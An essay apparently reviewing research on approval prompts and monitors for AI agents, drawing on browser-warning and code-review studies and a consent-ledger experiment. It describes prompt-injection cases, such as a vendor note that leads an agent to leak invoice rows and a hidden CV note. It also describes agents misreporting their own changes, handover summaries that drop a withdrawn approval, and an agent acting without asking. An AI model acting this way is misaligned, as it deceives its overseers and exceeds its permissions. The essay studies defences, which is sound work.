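The harness should put every entry in exactly one line, so that a program can check that the counts add up to 240. The total should appear at the top because it can itself be a warning, as it was for Grigorev. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends linking every claim in a summary to evidence that the reviewer can inspect, and marking any gaps explicitly, as Caper's reports do for omitted events.

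### How size and order affect reviews

Evidence from code review suggests that people don't spread their attention evenly over a long list. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 participants, mostly software developers, to review a change to five files. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants.

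| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that misses one case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing `break` statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the missed case was statistically significant. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most didn't think a file's position had affected whether they found the bugs. If order matters this much among five files, there is a real risk that reviewers will overlook a database whose name puts it 151st.

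Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) also studied size in *Does Order Matter?*, using 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. If that effect is constant, going from 5 to 20 files cuts the odds by roughly three quarters. Comments are an imperfect sign of attention, though, since a reviewer may read a correct file and have nothing to write.

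The link between size and missed bugs is less clear. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it was a bug fix. By this measure, over 60% of files in pull requests with two or three files had a missed bug, compared with 35.1% in those with ten files and over 59% in those with more than 20. The researchers suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. But the measure is too crude to show that ten files is ideal, because the later fix may be unrelated to the earlier change, and more than half of all the files count as buggy.

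Long records of agents' work cause similar problems. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors when they checked a verbose list of an agent's steps, even though the list included summaries.

None of these studies used infrastructure plans. A plan with 231 identical entries is easier to skim than 240 different files, but someone skimming it could miss the one entry that differs.

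### What models leave out of summaries

A harness could give the whole plan to a language model and ask for a summary. The main risk is that the summary leaves out something important, such as a change to the database, even though every sentence in it is true. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that omissions are hard to check because there is no text to inspect.

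There don't seem to be any published tests of how well models summarise Terraform plans, and the closest test uses short programs. Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, made 150 small changes to 50 programs and checked whether a model's explanation changed accordingly. GPT-4's did in 49.3% of cases and GPT-5.2's in 85.3%. In a separate test on programs of increasing complexity, GPT-4's score fell from 76.5% on single functions to 17.3% on programs that do several things at once. The researchers didn't repeat that test with GPT-5.2.

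Some explanations were too general to mention the altered part, and others described what such code normally does. When a function meant to return the smallest item returned the last one instead, GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest. A model could similarly describe the 240 changes as a tagging update, because most of them are tag changes. However, the models in this test saw only the altered program, whereas a plan marks each change explicitly, which should make it easier to summarise.

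Agents' descriptions of their own code changes can also be incomplete or wrong. Using a score that misses many cases, Gong and colleagues flagged 1.7% of 23,247 agent-written pull requests as badly described. They then examined 432 descriptions that people had judged partly or wholly inconsistent with the code. Of these, 22.0% left out significant changes and 45.4% claimed changes that the agent hadn't made.

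Agents' descriptions score better on other measures. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.94 between agents' descriptions and their code changes, based on an automated comparison of meaning. But a summary that left out one of the 240 changes would probably score about as well as a complete one.

Newer models still omit items. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a test on professional spreadsheets, describes a request for all rental agreements that met either of two conditions. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 listed six of the nine qualifying agreements and included no wrong ones.

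An omission can also lead another agent to act without permission. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tested agents that take over a task using the previous agent's summary. In the clearest cases, someone had granted and later withdrawn approval, and the summary either left out the withdrawal or treated a maintenance window as sufficient permission. In two such tasks, the new agent went ahead in 18 of 24 runs, compared with two of 24 after the researchers neutralised the misleading sentence.

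A second model is a poor safeguard against omissions. Fox and colleagues gave models pairs of medical notes that differed in one fact and measured how often the models rated the flawed note lower. Depending on the design, the models rated it lower for 79% to 94% of notes with an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of notes with a missing one, where guessing would give 50%. Listing the facts first and then looking for each one in the note worked better, but the most sensitive version caught only 36.9% of the incomplete notes.

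*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested models on an easier task, giving them both the original text and the shortened one. On code changes, the best of 14 models scored an F1 of only 40.0% when naming the missing lines. These models are now old, but even at the time an ordinary program could have done the task perfectly.

That suggests a better way to divide the work. A plan is structured data, so a program can group the entries, count them and check that each one belongs to a line in the summary. The model only has to put each line into words. It can still word a line badly, for example by writing "Turns on encryption for the orders database", but it can't leave the database out of the list.

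### Measuring a summary

A useful measure is the share of harmful changes that remain visible in the first *k* lines:

*visible*(*k*) = *harmful changes stated in the first k lines* / *all harmful changes in the plan*

A predicted change should count as "stated" only if the summary states it directly. *OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in summaries of hospital records, distinguishes facts that a summary states directly, reflects indirectly or leaves out. "Turns on encryption for the orders database" reflects the replacement indirectly, but an approver wouldn't learn from it that the orders will disappear.

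Suppose people judged three of the 240 changes harmful: the database replacement, the log deletion and the closed port. With *k* = 3, the summary ordered by expected harm scores 100%. Ordering the groups by count scores at most 33%, because the tags and the unpredictable updates take the first two lines. Ordering by name scores 0% if the first three entries are tag updates.

The people who label the harmful changes shouldn't use the harness's own scores, because the test would then only compare the harness with itself. Planting a known harmful change in a real plan avoids this, much as Khatib and colleagues planted changes in programs. The test should also include harmless plans, to count false alarms.

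Even a perfect result on a small test doesn't rule out serious mistakes. If summaries show the planted change in all 100 test plans, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 plans without a miss.

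## Whether stating consequences in warnings changes decisions

A summary that mentions a database deletion on its first line helps only if the approver reads that line, understands it and acts on it. Researchers have tested each of these steps with other computer warnings, mainly in web browsers and on phones. Most of the experiments predate AI agents, but some recorded what people did in ordinary use, on a larger scale than any study of agents.

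### Noticing, understanding, complying and deciding correctly

A warning can succeed by getting people to notice it, understand it, comply with it by giving up the action, or make the right decision, but one doesn't guarantee the next. *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, points out that even experts dismiss warnings they understand, because they find them unimportant.

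Studies usually report the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people dismiss to carry on. This rate can fall without decisions improving, because it also falls when people refuse harmless actions (false blocks). Suppose people see 1,000 warnings, only 20 of which concern a real danger. The table compares three invented designs for this case.

| Warning | Refusals | Dangerous actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Correct decisions |
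|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 6 of 20 | 294 of 980 | 692 |
| More forceful | 600 | 12 of 20 | 588 of 980 | 404 |
| More informative | 67 | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 949 |

The forceful warning doubles refusals without helping people tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. The informative warning is the best of the three, but a study that measured only compliance would rank it last because it has by far the highest click-through rate.

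Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. The forceful warning prevents six more unsafe approvals than the original warning but causes 294 more false blocks. That is worthwhile only if an unsafe approval does more than 49 times as much harm as a false block, which might be true if the action deletes a company's main database.

### Browser warnings in ordinary use

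In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Some warnings were about sites that spread harmful software (malware) or impersonate other sites to steal passwords (phishing). Others were about certificates, which sites use to prove their identity to the browser.

| Warning | Click-through rate in Firefox | Click-through rate in Chrome |
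|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Both browsers took their malware and phishing warnings from a list that was very rarely wrong, so complying with these warnings was almost always the right decision.

A certificate warning is much harder to judge. It can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection, but it also appears when a site's owner has set up the certificate badly or let it expire. Someone who recognises a harmless mistake can reasonably continue. The 70.2% therefore doesn't measure how many people decided badly, and neither does Claude Code's approval rate.

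Click-through rates also depend on whether the product saves users' earlier answers. Firefox by default saved an exception for a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning has a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. The same problem would affect comparisons between agent products, because some let users choose "don't ask again".

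The study offers some evidence that specific text matters. Chrome explained the particular certificate problem in the main warning, and people clicked through 57.4% of the warnings about expired certificates but 81.8% of those about certificates from an unknown issuer. Firefox listed the problem only in a second window, where people went ahead between 80% and 88% of the time for all the common errors. Akhawe and Felt suggest that moving this information into Firefox's main warning could reduce click-throughs.

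However, the errors were not randomly assigned to people, and different errors may occur on different kinds of site. Firefox users had also clicked twice to continue before they saw the details, so most had probably already decided to proceed.

The evidence against hiding information behind a link is stronger. People clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". If an approval prompt showed the command but put the deletion behind a "Show effects" link, people would probably click that link no more often.

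### Chrome's new text and new design

In 2014, Google replaced Chrome's certificate warning. The old title was "The site's security certificate is not trusted!", and the text below it was about certificates, servers and the operating system. The new title was "Your connection is not private", followed by a sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit cards. This is very similar to replacing a command with a description of its consequences.

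In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) first tested whether people understood the new text. They collected 7,537 answers to short surveys, in which each person saw a picture of a warning and answered one question about it. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email (the correct answer) or give the computer malware. Correct answers rose from 37.7% with the old text to 49.2% with the new text, but guessing would give 50%.

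Another question was what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. With either text, only 18% chose the correct answer, bank statements. More than 60% chose "All of the above", which included films they had watched and documents on their own computer. The new text listed examples of data at risk, but people still greatly overestimated the danger.

The researchers then showed different versions to randomly chosen users of Chrome's test releases.

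| Text | Design | Share of warnings at which people turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

With the old design, the new text added only 1.2 percentage points. Even with more than 4,000 warnings per version, chance alone could produce a gap that size. If we treat the warnings as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.8 to 3.2 points.

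The new design added another 26 points. It had a bright blue button for turning back, and users had to click "Advanced" to see the link for continuing. After Google released this version to everyone, the share of users who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of wording. The button for continuing was slightly larger with the new text, because its label had a different length, and this may have hidden a small benefit from the wording. The experiment also didn't test the old text with the new design, so the results can't show whether the new text helps once a design has made people pause.

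Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings were caused by real attacks, so nobody knows whether the new design improved people's decisions. It may have worked like the forceful warning in the invented example. The researchers considered understanding more important than compliance and were disappointed that they had achieved only compliance.

The results also don't show that stating consequences is useless. Chrome's sentence was the same every time except for the site's address, and it described something that only might be happening. Felt and colleagues suggest testing a warning that is highly specific to the situation, such as one that shows the user's own Facebook login details.

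### Android permissions and the user's own data

Android phones used to list an app's permissions just before installation. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and watched others install apps on their own phones. Of the users they watched, only 17% looked at the permissions, and 42% didn't know the list existed. In the survey, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allow.

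People can evidently comply with a warning that they don't understand. Five of the 25 people in the laboratory study had cancelled an installation because of permissions, but only two of those five both noticed permissions and understood them fairly well. Of the other three, two understood very little of what the permissions meant, and one of those two couldn't describe any of them correctly.

One of Android's headings, "Services that cost you money", did state a consequence. The permission to call phone numbers appeared under it in smaller type. When the researchers asked what this permission allowed, 35.3% correctly chose placing calls, but 31.8% thought the app could charge purchases to their credit card. The heading was true and plainly worded, but so broad that people imagined the wrong cost. "Changes customer data" would be too broad in the same way as a description of a command that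 deletes 1,204 customers.

People also found it hard to tell what an app couldn't do. After reading the list for an app they knew, only nine of 25 correctly judged whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Some of the others thought internet access or the permission about phone calls would be enough to let it send them. An approver may similarly wonder whether a list of effects is complete, so the prompt should state which effects the harness checked for and didn't find.

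Felt and colleagues recommend that permission warnings describe risks instead of resources, and suggest replacing "full Internet access" with "use your data plan". They didn't test this, because everyone in the study saw Android's own wording. Their example also shows how stating one consequence can mislead by leaving out a much worse one, because an app with internet access could also send the user's private data to someone else.

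Harbach (2014), in *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures*, tested a more specific permission screen that illustrated each risk with the user's own data. For an app that requests access to photos, for example, such a screen might show one of the photos on the phone. He reports that in two experiments, one in a laboratory and one online, people paid more attention to the permissions and made more privacy-conscious choices about which apps to install.

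This is the best evidence here that a concrete consequence can change what people do. But the new screen also looked different from the usual one and caused negative feelings, either of which could have made people more careful. A more privacy-conscious choice also isn't always a better one. For example, rejecting a good photo editor because it needs access to photos is a false block.

Another part of Harbach's thesis suggests why stating consequences might help. He asked 210 people to name the risks of five online activities, such as shopping and banking. They could name up to 20 each, but the median was seven. When he later showed them a list of 22 common risks, about three quarters claimed to know at least 15 of them. People may exaggerate what they know when ticking boxes, but the gap is large. A consequence in an approval prompt could remind someone of a danger they would recognise but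 wouldn't have thought of.

### Making people look, and making it easy to agree

*Your Attention Please*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, describes three experiments on "attractors", which are methods of drawing people's attention to the important words in a warning. Some attractors only changed how the text looked, while others briefly blocked the risky choice. The experiments compared the attractors by showing different versions to different people.

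According to Felt and colleagues' summary, small hurdles of this kind improved people's decisions about installing software, which is a better outcome than fewer installations. But the attractors changed how people reached the information, so the improvement isn't evidence for any particular wording. It suggests that people may not read even a good description of consequences unless something prompts them to.

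Making a warning harder to dismiss doesn't reliably stop people by itself. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox required one, yet Chrome's users did so more often. Of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks to ignore a certificate warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as often as they have to. Felt and colleagues cite gains of 2 to 15 percentage points from hiding the unsafe option, depending on how complicated each extra step is. A step that makes the approver look at the name of the database is probably more useful than a second "Are you sure?".

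Layout can also push people towards agreement. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) showed cookie requests to 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than the control group did. They were also worse at recalling what they had chosen and regretted their choices more often.

Regret is a useful measure because it compares a choice with what the person wanted. The default button increased acceptance but led to worse decisions by this measure. A highlighted "Allow" button in an approval prompt could have the same effect, even if the text above it clearly describes the consequences.

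### Explicit consequences in product warnings

Before writing Chrome's new warning text, Felt and colleagues reviewed some of the research on warnings for chemicals, medicines and tools, which have a longer history. They report that people are more likely to understand and obey a warning that describes the risk explicitly and unambiguously. People are also more likely to follow concrete instructions, such as "open a window" instead of "use in a well-ventilated room".

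But they also found that advice from this research conflicts. A warning should be specific and complete, but also brief and free of technical terms, because people often skip long text. For Chrome, they chose a short, simple sentence and gave up some detail, though they acknowledge that a longer or more technical text might have been easier to understand correctly. Information alone doesn't always change behaviour, as when people read nutrition labels and still don't choose the healthier product.

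Consequence statements may be less useful for approvals than results from product warnings suggest. Opening a window while using a strong solvent is nearly always sensible, so obeying the warning is nearly always the right decision, as it is with the browsers' malware warnings. Most approval prompts, however, concern harmless actions, so a sentence that makes people more cautious about everything could improve compliance and still lead to worse decisions.

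### Habituation

Timing data from Chrome are consistent with habituation, a strong tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many of them. About half of the click-throughs on the most common certificate error happened within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.2 and 2.7 seconds for the two less common errors. Three of the ten Android users who knew about the permissions but didn't look at them volunteered that they used to read them. At the time, about 90% of apps showed a permission warning.

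Habits formed with one kind of request can carry over to others. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) varied a consent request shown to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the request resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. The researchers think people had learned to click through licence agreements, which usually leave no real choice, and did the same here. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and whether people opened the online help to tell careful answers from automatic ones.

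Polite wording and button labels that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent, so wording had some effect even among people with strong habits. But this wording indicated that they could refuse, without describing what would happen if they agreed.

A user could likewise ignore an agent's prompt to delete a database if it looks exactly like the previous 40 prompts to run tests. Varying the appearance of warnings seems to help. Anthony Vance, a professor at Brigham Young University, found that small but noticeable changes made security alerts harder to ignore (CIO, 2017). He also tried warnings that moved or zoomed, according to the security company Pindrop.

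These tests changed only how a warning looked, so they don't show whether specific, changing text slows habituation. There is some reason to expect that it would, since a list of deleted files that differs each time may be worth reading each time, while a fixed warning contains nothing new after the first reading. But if 95 of 100 descriptions are of harmless actions, people could learn to skip them too. Movement or a special colour would also become familiar if every prompt had it, so a harness should keep such signals for rare and serious effects.

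When a warning appears also matters. Vance worked with Chrome's engineers to find better times, such as after a video ended or while a page was loading. People were significantly less likely to ignore a warning that didn't interrupt another task. An agent that needs approval for a non-urgent action could wait for such a pause, although the state may change in the meantime and make the preview wrong.

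### What carries over to agent approvals

The findings on where to put information should carry over well to descriptions of agent actions, because they depend on how people read rather than on the warning's subject. The main text should state, in specific words, the effect that would decide the user's choice. The button for agreeing shouldn't be highlighted, since that makes agreement the easy choice.

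Chrome's warning design, which succeeded by favouring turning back, is a poor model for most approval prompts. Leaving a suspicious website usually loses the user little, but refusing a harmless command stops work they asked for. A harness could sensibly use such a design when it detects that an action would permanently delete something, and otherwise keep the two buttons equally prominent.

It is also uncertain how long the benefits would last. Chrome's new warning still worked months after its release, but most users saw no more than one certificate warning a month. People who work with agents may see dozens of prompts a day.

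Wording may matter more for agents than it did for Chrome. The browser couldn't determine whether an attack was under way, so people had to guess how likely one was. A harness that has run a migration on a copy of the database can display "Deletes three tables, including `customers`". The approver then only has to decide whether the user wanted that. The audience reminders in the Facebook trial gave people specific facts of this kind, although that trial was small. None of the browser experiments tested text with such definite information.

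Many people who use agents are programmers, and technical skill may not make them more careful. Firefox users on Linux clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. Akhawe and Felt suspect that skilled users are more willing to take risks, but they did not measure skill directly.

Laboratory experiments on agent approvals will probably show more carelessness than occurs in real work. The thesis *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* notes that people are more likely to take risks in an experiment than in daily life. In one laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt reviewed, 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task.

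Field studies avoid this problem. Cao (2020) followed 1,780 Android users in ten countries for 30 days, recording which permissions they granted and surveying them during normal use. A similar study of agents could ask people, shortly after they approve an action, what they expected it to change.

To find out whether consequence descriptions work, researchers would have to vary the text and the layout separately, including the combination that the Chrome experiment left out. They would also have to mix actions known to be harmful with actions known to be harmless, so that they could count unsafe approvals and false blocks.

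## How people decide on agent actions when shown their effects

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* comes closest to such an experiment for AI agents. Eighty people decided whether to allow an agent's proposed actions. Half of the actions broke the user's rules, so the researchers could count both unsafe approvals and false blocks. They were testing their own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval prompt that describes the combined effect of the proposed action and the agent's earlier steps.

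### A permitted file with restricted contents

In the study's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains an attacker's instructions, follows them, and copies the individual invoice rows into `report.csv`. Later, it asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The problem with this request is in the file's contents, which the agent added several steps earlier. Nothing in the request itself looks wrong, because the user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Showing the auditor's full name and organisation would only make the request look safer.

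The researchers call this a cumulative violation, because an approver can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. A local violation, such as an email to someone the user has ruled out, is visible in the call itself. An approver could open `report.csv` and see the rows, but checking the contents is harder with a long document or figures that don't show where they came from.

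### How the ledger traces a file's origins

A separate program, the monitor, records the agent's tool calls and their effects without relying on the agent's own account. For each file, it keeps a set of sources that the contents may have come from. Let *L*(*z*) be the set of sources for file *z*. If the agent reads files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and then writes a new file *z′*, the new file inherits all of their sources:

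*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

The raw invoice rows therefore remain a source of `report.csv` even if the agent renames the file or converts it to another format. This can overcount sources, because the agent may read a file without using anything from it.

Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's rules. It returns "allowed", "violation" or, if its records are incomplete, "unknown". A harness can use these verdicts to block actions automatically, but the people in the experiment never saw them. They saw a prompt based on four design principles:

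- Quote the user's original instruction, so the approver doesn't have to remember it.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient as the monitor recorded them, and check again if the call changes after the review.
- Combine the proposed action and the relevant earlier steps into one statement of the consequence.
- Link every claim to its evidence, and show any gaps in that evidence.

In the invoice example, the statement above the buttons begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the agent would send it to the approved auditor. The approver has to decide whether sending it would break the "summary totals only" rule.

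That wording is imprecise because it also fits a harmless file of totals, which is built from raw invoice rows too. To tell the two files apart, the approver has to check the history next to the statement, which shows that the agent selected the rows themselves rather than totals. A statement such as "`report.csv` contains 312 individual invoices, not just totals" would describe the effect directly, but the harness would have to inspect the file to write it.

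### Four prompts and 960 decisions

The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four prompts. Each person made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about violations. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with up to 12 steps before the request.

The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third, a log, also included the user's instruction and every earlier step in time order. The fourth, a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence.

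| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact call | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

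Unsafe approvals fell from 66 with the short description to 39 with the log and 29 with the ledger, so most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of those extra facts may be smaller in practice, because the two simplest prompts left out the user's instruction, which someone supervising their own agent would often remember.

Comparing the ledger with the log isolates the effect of stating the consequence. After adjusting for task type, task length and decision order, the researchers estimated that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true effect under their model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger could therefore reduce unsafe approvals substantially, have no effect or increase them slightly. If the true reduction is about eight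 points, a study would need very roughly 90 people per prompt, instead of 20, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

The other comparisons are similarly uncertain. Compared with the log, the ledger changed legitimate approvals by an estimated −1.7 points (interval −10.9 to 7.5), so it might cause many more false blocks. It changed comprehension by an estimated +5.1 points (interval −4.1 to 14.8). The clearest difference is that people decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger, though the interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) only just excludes zero. They found both prompts about equally demanding, and much more demanding than the short description.

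### Effects that pass through several files

The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on a connection across several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with either prompt. These are too few cases to rule out a small benefit, but the ledger should help most with this kind of problem.

The researchers suspect that a single statement leaves out too much when data passes through several steps. Suppose an agent reads a list of salaries, calculates the average for each department, and adds a chart of the averages to a presentation for customers. "This presentation was built from the salary list" is true, but the approver also needs to know what happened in between, because the "average" for a department with only one employee is that person's salary. The researchers suggest showing a small diagram or the steps in order. In this example, it might work even better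 to state the specific effect: "Slide 6 reveals the salary of the only person in Legal."

In 12-step tasks, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe requests with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log, so long tasks weren't a problem in themselves. The ledger highlights the relevant steps, which take work to find in a long log.

### A more realistic mix of requests

Half of the requests in the experiment were violations, but most actions that real agents propose are harmless. The table therefore applies the experiment's approval rates to 1,000 requests, ten of which are violations.

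| Prompt | Unsafe approvals | False blocks | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 5.5 | 83 | 912 |
| Log | 3.3 | 124 | 873 |
| Ledger | 2.4 | 140 | 857 |

The ranking by correct decisions is now the reverse of the experiment's. Compared with the log, the ledger prevents less than one unsafe approval and adds about 16 false blocks. That is worthwhile only if an unsafe approval is more than about 20 times as harmful as a false block. The ledger produces more correct decisions than the log only if more than one in six requests is a violation.

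These rates would probably change if people rarely saw a violation. They would likely refuse less and, through habituation, read less. The researchers recommend varying the share of violations in future studies.

The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media. The volunteers judged invented requests, so their decisions had no real consequences. A professional who handles a company's invoices might be more careful, or more hurried. The researchers describe the results as exploratory, and they didn't preregister the study by publishing their planned analysis before collecting the data. This leaves more room to choose, even unintentionally, the comparisons that look best.

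### How often the monitor finds violations

Every consequence statement in the experiment was correct, but a real monitor will miss some violations. In a separate test with 120 scripted violations, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. When it did not trace the files' origins, the monitor detected 48 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69.

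Automatically blocking every violation and unknown reduced the harmful actions carried out by one agent from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, and by another from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. But when the monitor's records were incomplete, it detected only 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking the unknowns cut the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%.

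### Faster checking and false confidence

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a similar idea on finished work. Twelve employees of a large technology company checked answers that an agent had found on the web. They checked half of the answers using a standard record of the agent's steps, and the other half using a new display that also listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, and marked whether the agent had met each requirement. Each item linked to the relevant screenshots.

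People judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display, barely more than the 35 with the standard one. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one, although the interval for this difference includes zero. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one.

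In the ledger experiment, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. One possible reason is that the ledger's statements were always true. The new display based its green check marks on the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got one even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. The tasks also differed, and both studies were small, so this explanation needs a direct test.

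People in both studies knew they were supposed to look for problems. The 303 participants in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) didn't know this when they worked with agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated. One agent recommended a job candidate because of a hidden note in a CV, and another raised the displayed price of a travel company's competitor. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual.

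Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed a problem and only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The share who noticed was 20.0% with a reminder next to each of the agent's answers and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them when the output was suspicious. The differences between the warnings are less certain than they look, because the paper gives two sets of group sizes, about 100 people each in one and 183, 60 and 60 in the other.

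The alerts worked best where people could easily check the agent's work. For a cover letter, the share of people who noticed the attack rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert. For a travel booking, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. This supports putting specific, checkable effects in a prompt, because an alert alone leaves the person to find the problem. Alerts can also backfire, as many people who missed the attack reported trusting the agent more afterwards, and some took the alerts as a sign of a careful, well-designed system.

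### What current agents ask

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four of them gave users a fixed set of choices, such as always allowing an action, blocking it or deciding each time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, did not let users set permissions for the remote browser it controlled. The researchers found users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review by a model, with little information about how that review worked.

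Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when it was set to ask first. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.

They also found a prompt that included a false statement about its consequences. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, asked for permission to delete files in a folder and indicated that this permission would end when the user began a new task. The new task did start without the permission, but the old task kept it and could use it again if reopened. Someone who allowed a single clean-up might have unknowingly left that permission in place for months. Because these products change quickly, the faults may no longer exist.

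### Design advice compared with the evidence

Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025, updated September 2026), part of AWS's software design guidelines, gives the most detailed public advice on writing approval prompts. It recommends telling users whether they can reverse a change and what could go wrong. If an action can't be undone, it recommends naming the consequence in the prompt's title.

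One of its sample prompts reads "Allow deleting 3 database clusters?" It names the clusters and warns that their data and automated backups will also be deleted and that other services still rely on two of them. Grigorev would have learned about the backups from a prompt like this. The advice not to preselect the "allow" button for risky actions also fits the evidence from cookie requests.

Other parts of the Cloudscape guidelines fit the evidence less well. They make the description optional and include no standard place for the user's original instruction or the agent's earlier steps. In the invoice example, a prompt that followed the guidelines could read "Allow `send_email`? Sends report.csv to the auditor." This would be accurate, but the approver would have no reason to refuse.

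The guidelines also don't cover how to check that a description is true. Another sample prompt, for approving `npm test`, includes the statement "No files are modified and nothing is published." But as with `make clean`, what `npm test` does depends on the project, so the harness can't verify this from the command alone.

The guidelines recommend asking more of users when an action is riskier, and a small study suggests which actions people care about. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. Emailing a professor received the lowest rating for trust (3.10 out of 5) and the highest for wanting the agent to ask first (4.65). Checking which file to submit for a grade had higher stakes but didn't get the same reaction, probably because the students could verify the result. Because only one task involved email,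 the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of another person seeing the message.

Some students regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they rated the result a success. Counts of unsafe approvals and false blocks don't include these cases, because the action itself was fine. A preview also lets people change a harmless action they would have done differently.

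Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, reviewed 22 agent systems and proposed regulating parts of their interfaces. They warn that too little detail weakens oversight and too much overwhelms people. The ledger experiment gives some idea of this trade-off, since people made fewer unsafe approvals with the log than with the exact call, but took 15 seconds longer and refused slightly more legitimate requests. Feng and colleagues also warn that agents might learn to nudge people towards approval, which is another reason to have a separate program write the description. They recommend testing interface rules on users because well-meant requirements can backfire.

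### When the summary is wrong

No study covered here gave people deliberately false descriptions of consequences before they approved an agent's action. The ledger's designers call for such a study, because a confident but incorrect description could make people less careful than no description at all.

An early participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* asked an agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The agent's record listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart on the website contained only two.

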